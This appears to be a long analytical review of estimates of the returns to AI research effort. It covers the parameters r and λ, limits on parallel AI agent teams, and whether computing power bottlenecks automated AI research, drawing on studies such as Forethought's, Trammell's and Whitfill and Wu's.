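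Forethought uses these results to estimate that r for AI software in general is between about 1 and 4. It starts from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 because image recognition is closer to leading AI systems than SAT solvers or linear programming are. A preliminary analysis by Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and colleagues worked, suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

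Forethought then raises the estimate because training efficiency leaves out other kinds of progress, such as improvements made after training and techniques that make a model run faster. Forethought suggests that including these could increase r by up to a factor of two. New abilities might increase r by another factor of two, because being able to do something for the first time can be worth more than doing an old task more efficiently.

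These two adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they change only the output. If post-training work is newer than the rest of the field, the number of people doing it has probably grown faster, so including its benefits without its researchers would make r too high. Forethought also lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2 for a future in which computing power stops growing.

As a rough check, Forethought looks at algorithms outside AI. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of around 4. But most programmers do not design new algorithms, and Forethought gives this estimate little weight.

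### Papers, patents and benchmark scores

Estimates of r depend as much on the measure of output as on the measure of effort. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that annual numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, have doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. For the same research effort, using benchmarks would therefore give an r three to four times as high as using papers.

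The main benchmark measure is an index of 8,858 tests, each pairing a task with a dataset. It rises when new methods beat old records, when they beat more records at once, and when researchers introduce new tests. It also gives more weight to tests that many teams have entered. A larger field produces more tests and more results, so the index may rise partly because more people are taking part.

To explain the growth in output, Douglas and Verstyuk use a production function:

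output = A × computing^0.2 × labour^0.8

Here A is productivity, computing is the total processing power of private computers in the US, and labour is the number of US computer scientists and systems analysts. Doubling the number of researchers with computing fixed would raise output by 74%, compared with 15% for doubling computing power with labour fixed.

Computing power has doubled about every two years, or 35% a year in logarithms. Multiplying this by 0.2 gives 7% a year, enough to double output every ten years. Douglas and Verstyuk use this calculation to explain why papers and patents have grown so much more slowly than computing power. But the calculation attributes all the growth in papers to computing power, and any increase in the number of researchers should have added to that growth.

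Douglas and Verstyuk set the exponents at 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for computing. They based these values on wages in the US scientific research industry rather than estimating them from AI research. Wages made up about 80% of the value that the industry produced in 2017, and economists expect each input's share of income to equal its elasticity in a competitive industry with constant returns.

This method assumes that the two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both researchers and computers always doubles output. That rules out crowding and any benefit from having more colleagues, which are the effects we need to measure in a study of field size. Income shares show only how important labour is relative to computing. They would be the same if the exponents were 0.4 and 0.1, but then doubling both inputs would raise output by only 41%. The 0.8 is therefore not evidence that λ is close to 0.8.

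The equation also has no term for problems becoming harder, so it can't be used to estimate r. Douglas and Verstyuk report that it explains 88% of the variation in papers and 93% of the variation in patents. But many equations will fit about as well when all the quantities involved have grown for decades.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated both elasticities directly from 136 computer vision experiments. They measured progress by how much each new system improved on the usual baseline at the time. The elasticity was 0.15 to 0.18 for computing power and 0.28 to 0.30 for the research team. Together these come to 0.42 to 0.47, so doubling both would make a project's improvement only 34–39% larger.

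To measure each team's skill as well as its size, Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers. The network summarised the authors' past publications, citations, funding and institutions in the single number that best predicted how often their new paper would be cited and how prestigious its journal or conference would be. This number worked much better than a count of earlier papers or citations, especially for junior researchers.

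Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting number has no natural unit. It is therefore hard to say what doubling it would mean, and a different scale could give a different elasticity. Their result also concerns the resources of each project. Doubling the number of projects could have a larger effect than doubling the resources of each existing one, because the extra teams could try different ideas, but the effect would be smaller if they all tried the same idea. Their elasticities therefore do not give λ for the whole field, but they do show that constant returns are a strong assumption.

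### Recent estimates for leading AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues update the figures to September 2026 and focus on the leading AI companies. They cite three main estimates of annual efficiency growth. One is a factor of 3 for pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. The other two, factors of 3.5 and 10, cover the whole process of building a model. They also report that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5 per year.

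Total staff at these companies grew by a factor of 2 to 3 each year between 2023 and 2025. Cunningham and colleagues define research effort as a combination of staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems that help with research, each weighted by its share of spending. Because staff and chips have both grown about threefold a year, they assume that total effort has too. With efficiency also tripling each year, r is 1.10/1.10, or 1.

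The table shows how r changes with other growth rates. The slowest rate of effort growth could apply if the relevant group includes more than the leading companies, and the fastest could apply if AI agents have added a lot of research effort.

| Efficiency growth per year | Effort grows 1.5 times a year | 2 times | 3 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 times | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
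| 3.5 times | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 times | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The estimate of 1 is very sensitive to its inputs. If the companies' research effort had doubled each year instead of tripling, r would be 1.6. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, r would be 2.1. Even if effort has grown exactly threefold a year, the confidence interval for language model efficiency allows r to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

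The estimate that efficiency triples each year is based on language models from 2012 to 2023, but the staff figures start in 2022 or 2023. Few people worked on large language models in 2012, so research effort may have grown at a very different rate before the staff figures begin. Two or three years of staff records are also too few to show whether the companies have settled into steady growth. If λ is 0.5, a departure from the steady rate would take about two years to halve, even with the workforce doubling every year.

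### Frontier staff or the world's researchers

The number of AI researchers worldwide has grown much more slowly than the staff of the leading companies. NeurIPS submissions, for example, have grown only about 27% a year since 2017. If the number of researchers grew at that rate while efficiency tripled each year, r would be 4.6 instead of 1.

Which researchers to count depends on whose ideas improve the leading systems. Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some kind of AI software research, but that the vast majority are not trying to advance the most capable systems. That is a reason to count only the staff of the leading companies. But these companies can use any method that a university researcher publishes. In 2022, Besiroglu and colleagues noted that even secretive companies were fairly open about their AI research, so companies were also learning from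 one another. Counting only the companies' own researchers makes more sense if companies publish less.

If both groups contribute, total effort may not grow at a steady rate even when each group does. Suppose the number of researchers outside the leading companies starts at 10,000 and grows by 20% a year, while the number inside starts at 1,000 and triples each year. The total grows by 36% in the first year, to 15,000, and by 56% in the second, to 23,400. If efficiency triples each year, the shortcut gives an r of 3.5 for the first year and 2.5 for the second, even if the true r has not changed.

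A company that recruits from universities also adds nobody to the worldwide field. Counting only the company's staff is right if the recruits were previously doing unrelated work. If they were already producing ideas that the company used, its staff grew faster than the research effort it drew on, so the estimate of r is too low.

Company records usually count all employees, including sales and administrative staff. Suppose total staff triple in a year while the share doing research falls from 60% to 50%. The number of researchers grows only 2.5-fold. If efficiency triples over the same year, r is 1.2 when calculated from the number of researchers, instead of 1 when calculated from total staff.

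### Changes in researcher quality

As in other fields, rapid hiring may bring in less able researchers. If staff triple but average ability falls by 10%, effective effort grows only 2.7-fold. If efficiency also triples, the estimate of r rises from 1 to 1.1. The correction could instead lower r if high salaries now attract better researchers than before.

Correcting for changes in researchers' average ability makes little difference unless ability changes substantially every year. A single 10% fall would hardly affect an estimate based on ten years of growth. A 10% fall every year would leave average ability at about 35% of its original level after ten years, which seems implausible for a field with so many applicants.

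Erdil and colleagues warn that dividing research spending by wages may not fully correct for the rising pay of scarce researchers. Pay at leading AI companies has probably risen much faster than the average graduate's, so dividing by average graduate wages would overstate the growth in research effort and make the estimate of r too low.

### When AI agents do part of the research

Headcount has become a poorer measure of research effort now that AI agents write code and run experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run models that write and edit code for its own researchers had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this implies research effort has grown much faster than the number of employees.

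How much faster depends on the size of that share, which can't be worked out from the 100-fold figure alone. Coding inference must have started at no more than 1% of OpenAI's research computing power, since a share can't exceed 100%. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which is still small, or from 0.5% to 50%.

Suppose coding inference averaged 5% of research spending over those six months, and everything else, including total computing power, was growing threefold a year. With Cunningham and colleagues' weights, research effort would have been growing nearly fivefold a year. If efficiency were still only tripling each year, r would be 0.7. If inference averaged 1% of spending, effort would have been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and r would be 0.9.

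Another way to allow for AI is to estimate how much more each employee achieves with it. The evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collect varies widely. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Employees of the AI company Anthropic put the figure at about 4, which Cunningham and colleagues consider too high. Anthropic also reported that each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more research.

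Suppose staff triple each year for two years and AI doubles each person's productivity over the same period. If research effort depended only on the number of staff and their productivity, it would grow 18-fold, or 4.2 times a year. If efficiency tripled each year, r would then be 0.8. If we treated the eightfold increase in code as an eightfold increase in productivity, r would fall to 0.5.

These lower values assume that algorithmic progress has not sped up, which may be wrong. Most of the efficiency estimates rely on models released before coding agents became widespread, and companies have disclosed little about how much computing power they used to train later models. If effort has grown fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, r is 1.4, higher than the original estimate. Cunningham and colleagues keep the threefold growth in effort for their main calculation because it better matches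 the years in which analysts measured efficiency. A more recent estimate would need the companies' spending on staff, experiments and inference, and they have published almost nothing about their spending on inference.

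## How many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel

The leading AI companies have doubled or tripled their staff each year, which gives new researchers some time to find problems of their own. But once an AI system can do a researcher's job, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow, and its research workforce could grow a hundredfold within months. The effect on research progress would then depend on λ, the immediate returns to research effort, at sizes no field has reached.

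Forecasters usually assume that λ is the same at every size, which implies that enough researchers could produce any speed of progress.

### A ceiling on useful research effort

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) argues that adding researchers is unlikely to speed up research without limit. He imagines a team of engineers trying to cut production costs at a robot factory. Today's engineers couldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many joined the team. They would have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

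In Trammell's model, whichever of two inputs is scarcer limits the effective research effort. One is the supply of researchers and equipment. The other is "parallelization technology", the means of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results, such as the software that Anthropic has developed for teams of AI agents. In the notation of the idea production function, this amounts to

growth rate of A = α · min(S, P)^λ · A^(−β)

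where P is the most effort that a field can absorb with its current tools. If λ is 0.5 and P is ten times current effort, a tenfold increase in effort makes progress 3.2 times as fast, and any further increase adds nothing until P rises. Past growth may reveal little about P, because Trammell thinks that researchers have usually been scarcer than the means of coordinating them.

The number of AI researchers who can usefully work in parallel is limited partly because some steps in an experiment have to follow others. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it can't finish a single experiment sooner unless that experiment's computations can run in parallel or the chips are faster. The company also can't try every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too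 many to store.

Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computer science, shows how such a limit affects λ. If 10% of a project must be done in sequence and researchers can divide the rest perfectly, ten researchers finish 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 finish 9.2 times as fast, and 1,000 finish 9.9 times as fast. An analyst would estimate a λ of 0.72 from the first tenfold increase, 0.24 from the second and 0.03 from the third.

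Coordination also limits how many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel. A million of them are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and spread out across the promising directions. Otherwise they duplicate work, as human scientists sometimes do. Finding better ways to coordinate them is a research problem.

Trammell distinguishes three cases after automation. If the ceiling on useful parallel research rises at least as fast as research inputs, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly than research inputs but faster than steady growth requires, progress still accelerates, though less quickly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

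For example, suppose r is 2 and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling also makes further progress harder, so the company needs 41% more effective effort to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. If each doubling also doubles the number of researchers who can usefully work in parallel, the company is in the first case. If that number rises by 60%, the company is in the second case, and if it rises by 41%, the third. If r is below 1, progress on fixed hardware doesn't keep accelerating, no matter how many researchers can usefully work in parallel.

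There is almost certainly a limit to how many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel, but Trammell doesn't estimate it and says that hardly anyone has studied it. A limit of ten times the present workforce would matter almost immediately, while a limit of a million times might not matter for years.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

The values of λ in AI forecasts come mostly from studies of people or from judgement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes its main value of 0.75 from Bloom and colleagues, whose evidence comes from human workforces that grew over decades.

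A few AI researchers expected much lower returns to a very large increase in cognitive labour. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast. They expected this 900-fold increase in cognitive labour to make AI progress only 2 to 20 times as fast, which implies an average elasticity between 0.10 and 0.44. These are not estimates of λ for headcount alone, because the scenario also makes each researcher faster, and most of the five thought that the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. The sample was also tiny, and the interviews took place in March 2024.

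*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tries to improve on direct guesses with a thought experiment about three companies. All three have the same total computing power, measured in years of use of an H100, a common AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
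| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading company's after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one year. The post compares two other companies, SlowCorp, which has a week to work, and NormalCorp, which has a year, and guesses that NormalCorp would make at least ten times as much progress. If so, automation should also speed up progress at least tenfold, because the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. The post's best guess is 20-fold.

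The post allows for crowding by making the second increase in headcount fiftyfold, compared with fivefold for the first. According to the post, this is like assuming an exponent (λ) of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. The fiftyfold increase then counts as only about 3.2 times as much labour, roughly the same gain as from the fivefold one. AutomatedCorp's advantage therefore comes mainly from faster and better researchers, so a low λ for headcount would not remove it.

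The argument depends on the two steps being alike, but they may not be. A week may be too short for people to get started on a problem, which would hurt SlowCorp for reasons unrelated to AI. The post also considers a farmer who has balanced land and water. Having 100 times less water would ruin the harvest, but having 100 times more would hardly improve it. AI companies may have balanced researchers and chips in the same way.

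The post replies that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so there is probably no narrow range in which the two are in balance. It also imagines aliens who think 50 times as slowly as we do. If they ran the same thought experiment, their step up to automation would resemble our step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Unless we have some reason to think that returns start to diminish right at our own speed, we should expect the same from automation as the aliens should.

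Companies choose how many researchers to employ and have little reason to keep hiring once another researcher adds less than he or she costs, so returns to headcount have probably already started to fall at their current size. This reasoning is weaker for thinking speed, because no company has been able to hire people who think 50 times as fast.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring how much progress each group makes. Several experiments in 2026 came close to this.

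*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 100 copies of one fairly small language model on 12 tasks, including speeding up programs for AI chips and writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Each copy worked for 12 hours, either alone or in a team whose members shared a forum, and an automatic scorer rated every attempt.

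When agents work alone and only the best result counts, each added agent is another chance at a high score. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly μ + σ·√(2 ln N) when N is large. On a task about classifying the nodes of a network, single agents scored 52 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The exact formula predicts a best score of about 70 for 10 agents, 82 for 100 and 90 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

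Teams of ten averaged 79 on the same task, compared with 69 for the best of ten agents working alone. But on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, scores fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 on each of these tasks, by 8% to 30%. On two of them, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

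Wang and colleagues attribute the decline in large teams to copying. In one team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas quickly in a small team but can lead a large one to settle on a single approach. The evidence on large teams is thin, with only one to five runs for each size. In the teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so a better forum might have prevented some of the decline.

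*AIRA_2* (2026) tested smaller teams of agents on 30 machine learning competitions. Each agent had its own chip, so extra agents did not have to share computing power. The table gives the average percentage of human competitors that the agents would have beaten.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
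| 8, without sharing solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents did much better than one, but eight did no better than four after the first day. Eight agents that could not build on one another's solutions finished at about the same level as a single agent.

The largest experiment, reported in *Agensh* (2026), tested ordinary software development rather than research. Agents had six hours to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents reached 50.9% and 1,024 agents reached 55.1%. Each doubling added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. Research teams of this size might gain less, because an unsolved problem is harder to divide into parts in advance than a known program.

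Results on training language models, the task closest to AI research, are mixed. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four agents working in parallel beat one on three of four tasks, by 21% on one of them. The exception was improving the training of a small language model, where the three extra agents brought no gain. But in *AutoScientists* (2026), agents that organised themselves into three teams found seven improvements to a similar training program in 93 experiments, whereas a single agent found none in 100. This comparison shows that the teams chose better experiments, but not how their progress would change with more agents.

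The company Prime Intellect has run agents on a larger scale. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI systems made about 10,000 training runs and trained a small model in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compared 18 models on the same problem. Neither project varied the number of agents in a team, so neither can provide the curve Trammell wants.

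### Crowding or a shortage of easy improvements

Test scores and percentile ranks are not rates of progress, so most of these results can't be converted into λ. One of Wang and colleagues' tasks does measure speed. On average, a single agent made a program 3.6 times as fast as a reference version, and a team of ten made it 6.7 times as fast. If they all started from the reference version, the team achieved 2.8 doublings in the time that one agent achieved 1.8, which suggests a λ of about 0.17. The figure is low either because the ten agents interfered with one another's work or because the third doubling is harder than the first two.

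Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe how the second explanation could work. Improvements are apples on a tree, and an AI agent is a robot that picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

h·e^(−a−b) + (1 − h)·e^(−b)

where h is the share within the robot's reach, and a and b are the total efforts of agents and people, each multiplied by how quickly they find apples.

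One agent may match one person, but, as Cunningham and Shetty put it, "two agents are not as good as two humans". Suppose that agents can reach only 40% of the apples on a tree, and that one agent picks 90% of those in a week, or 36% of the whole tree. A person who can reach every apple might also pick 36% in a week. A second person would then pick 36% of what was left, bringing the total to 59%. A second agent would pick 90% of the remaining apples within reach, bringing the agents' total to only 39.6%.

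Only total effort appears in the formula, so two agents working together for a week pick exactly as many apples as one agent working for two weeks. The second agent adds little because the easy improvements are nearly gone, not because the agents crowd each other. Better coordination therefore wouldn't help, but a more capable model that could reach more of the apples would.

METR (2026) measured something similar using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. Its test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than 2. METR used interviews and an AI model's assessment of the code to estimate that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour.

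METR then had six AI models try to improve on the record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for model use and computing. The two best, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, improved the training time by about 1.5% and 1%, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. Two older models made no real progress. The horizons are very sensitive to the estimate of human costs. If people needed to spend only $1,000 for each 1% improvement, the two best models' horizons would be $120 and $160.

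Each METR run followed one agent as its spending accumulated, so the results show how easy gains run out for a single agent, not how adding agents affects progress. The easy gains also ran out only for the agents. For people, the cost of a 1% improvement had stayed about the same while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

An experimenter can isolate the effect of crowding by comparing groups that put in the same total effort. Eight agents working for 3 hours and one agent working for 24 both provide 24 hours of work, so easy improvements should be equally scarce for both. If crowding were a problem, the eight agents would do worse. In AIRA_2, they scored slightly higher, at 59.9 against 56.8. That gap is within the margin of error, but it widened to 7.5 points when both had used 144 hours of chip time. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that on the network task, doubling a single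 agent's session from 6 hours to 12 raised the average score by 0.7 points, while adding a second agent for 6 hours raised it by 5.4.

Returns to parallel work were therefore at least constant in these small teams. A lone agent tends to get stuck on one approach, and a second agent can try another. A shortage of easy improvements can stop a team's best score from rising, but it can't explain why scores fell between 64 and 100 agents when the teams had the same amount of time. Unless the decline is due to chance in a handful of runs, the larger teams had become too crowded.

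### Whether AI systems coordinate better than people

AI researchers have some advantages in working together. A new copy can start with everything an existing one knows, so it doesn't need years of training, and copies can exchange code and experimental records directly. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work at once. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent controlled a robot. The agents copied and merged one another's successful training methods without human help, and adding more agents and robots sharply reduced the time it took to find a method that worked.

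In the model of Nunn and colleagues, fast copying would also reduce the time lost to catching up. But if AI systems copy 100 times as fast relative to innovating and the workforce grows 10,000-fold, catching up becomes a bigger problem.

Companies made up of AI systems might also avoid some of the problems of large organisations. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought there could be large gains from removing executives who hold up information and departments that pursue their own interests. But the same researcher suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments that companies already manage to run.

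The main disadvantage is that copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If researchers' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.75, the best of 100 researchers is only about as good as the best of six independent ones. Developers could eventually train AI researchers to differ more than people do, but Trammell considers their current lack of diversity a severe limitation. The SlowCorp thought experiment assumes that developers have already solved this problem.

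Ways of organising people don't necessarily work for agents. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned all the work, teams did worse on all three tasks with reported results. Agents had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. On a task that involved tracing the source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68, below the average of 77 for teams with a forum.

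Splitting 100 agents into ten isolated teams required no extra resources and raised scores by 8% to 30% compared with one large team. In Trammell's terms, this is a small improvement in parallelization technology. Splitting helps only if someone can tell which team has the best answer, which was easy here because all 12 tasks had an automatic scorer. A company that had to train a large model to find out which of ten ideas was best would find it much harder to choose.

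## Whether computing power limits what extra researchers can do

Machine learning researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as people. Both have grown quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Some of the progress that analysts credit to more researchers may therefore have come from experiments that the extra chips made possible. Because the numbers of researchers and chips grew together, past progress can't directly show what more researchers would have achieved with the same chips.

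Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI can speed up a field: the strength of such bottlenecks, the share of research tasks that AI performs, and how productive it is at them.

### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and 1,000 chips, and it hires 900 more researchers without buying any chips. If every experiment needs one researcher and ten chips, the laboratory can still run only 100 experiments at once. The new researchers add nothing, because researchers and chips are strict complements. But if the new researchers can replace some experiments with careful analysis, or learn as much from smaller experiments, research speeds up without more chips.

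Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A common formula for combining them is

research effort = (½·E^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

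E is experimental compute and L is the number of researchers, and both start at 1. The table shows how much research effort rises if E stays at 1 and only L grows.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 4.5 times | 5 times |
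| 0 (strict complements) | no change | no change | no change |

Whether σ is 0.7 or 1 makes little difference for a tenfold increase in researchers, but it makes a sevenfold difference for a thousandfold increase. With σ at 2.58 and λ at 0.5, ten times as many researchers would make progress about 2.1 times as fast.

The value of 0.7 comes from a study of US manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times the current speed. But in those studies, the ratio of labour to capital usually changes by only a factor of about two, so they are a weak basis for predicting the effect of 1,000 times as many researchers.

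### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimates of σ for AI research. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. Computing and researchers are substitutes if companies respond to cheaper computing by spending a larger share of their budgets on it, and complements if they spend a smaller share.

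One version of Whitfill and Wu's model uses the total computing power available for research. The other uses the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models, because a company that trains models ten times as large may need experiments ten times as large to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute.

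The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same facts. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of a calculation halves and a company's training runs become eight times as large. A near-frontier experiment then costs four times as much. If the company now spends a larger share of its budget on computing, an analyst who counts calculations will see it switching to an input that has become cheaper, which suggests that computing and researchers are substitutes. An analyst who counts near-frontier experiments will see it paying more for an input it can't do without, which suggests that they are complements.

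| Data | σ with total computing power | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In theory, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers can't be negative, but the main estimate of −0.10 has a standard error of 0.18, so it is consistent with zero, which would make them strict complements. The estimate of 2.58 implies easy substitution, but it is less robust because calculating computing prices differently lowers it to slightly below 1.

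Research compute is the weakest part of the data. According to one press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this in effect assumes the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Using a fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the near-frontier regression, which helps explain why that regression accounts for 98% of the variation. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many wage figures come from sources such as job advertisements.

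There is some reason to prefer the near-frontier version. If only total computing power mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, but the estimate changes completely. This test is of little use, however, if both versions are wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent model of automated AI research, accepts that experimental compute could be a strong complement to labour but leaves the problem to future work.

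### Adjusting the returns for computing power

Even in the intermediate case, where σ is 1, fixed computing power greatly reduces the returns to adding researchers. Research effort is then E^γ · L^(1−γ), where γ (gamma) is the elasticity of effort with respect to computing power. Computing's share of research spending gives an estimate of γ, as with the exponents that Douglas and Verstyuk used.

Epoch AI's figures for three AI companies suggest that computing makes up about two thirds of their research spending. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs, which puts computing's share at 59% or more. The same calculation gives 75% for MiniMax and 72% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies. In research generally, by contrast, labour makes up about 70% of spending, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

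Most of this computing power goes into finding out what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final training of released models at 9.6% of that total. The equivalent shares of MiniMax's and Z.ai's own spending were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. Excluding final training runs would lower computing's share of research spending only slightly, to about 70% at both MiniMax and Z.ai.

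To see how much this matters, suppose that a company's staff grow 2.3-fold a year and its computing power 3.7-fold, which is roughly OpenAI's record from 2022 to 2025. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. In logarithms, these growth rates are 0.85, 1.30 and 1.10, so

growth of research effort = ⅔ × 1.30 + ⅓ × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.10 / 1.15 = 0.96

returns to researchers alone = ⅓ × 0.96 = 0.32

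If the company had always had twice as many researchers and twice the computing power, its methods would eventually be about 95% more efficient. With twice as many researchers but the same computing power, the gain would be only 25%.

Whitfill and Wu's model implies the same adjustment. When σ is 1, AI researchers can keep accelerating software progress on fixed hardware only if (1 − γ)·r is above 1. If γ, computing's share, is two thirds, r would have to be above 3. The adjustment lowers the computer vision estimate of r from 1.4 to about 0.5, and only the values above 3 in Forethought's range of 1 to 4 would meet the condition.

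The immediate returns shrink in the same way. If λ is 0.75, doubling both researchers and computing power makes progress 68% faster, but doubling researchers alone makes it only 19% faster. A field could therefore have strongly diminishing returns to headcount even if its researchers rarely duplicated each other's work.

However, spending shares may exaggerate the role of computing power. A company may stockpile chips or receive them as part of an investment deal. It may also want more researchers than it can recruit and train in a year, in which case an extra researcher would contribute more than their salary suggests. But dividing r by three is correct only if σ is 1. If σ is lower, the returns to researchers fall further as their number grows.

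### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements save a larger share of computing power in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that the algorithmic efficiency of language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without important innovations from this period. Together, the innovations they tested made small models only 7.9 times as efficient. Including published estimates for other changes, such as better training data, raises the total to about 76 times.

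Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes and extrapolated the results to the scale of leading models in 2023, where the gain was about 3,360-fold. A factor of 352 came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, the design behind current language models. A further factor of 3.7 came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. All the other innovations in the calculation together contributed a factor of 2.6.

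Over 11 years, the 76-fold gain for small models works out to about 1.5-fold a year, and the 3,360-fold gain for large models to about 2.1-fold. If research effort had tripled each year, r would be 0.4 for small models and 0.7 for large ones. The same discoveries produced much larger gains for companies with more chips.

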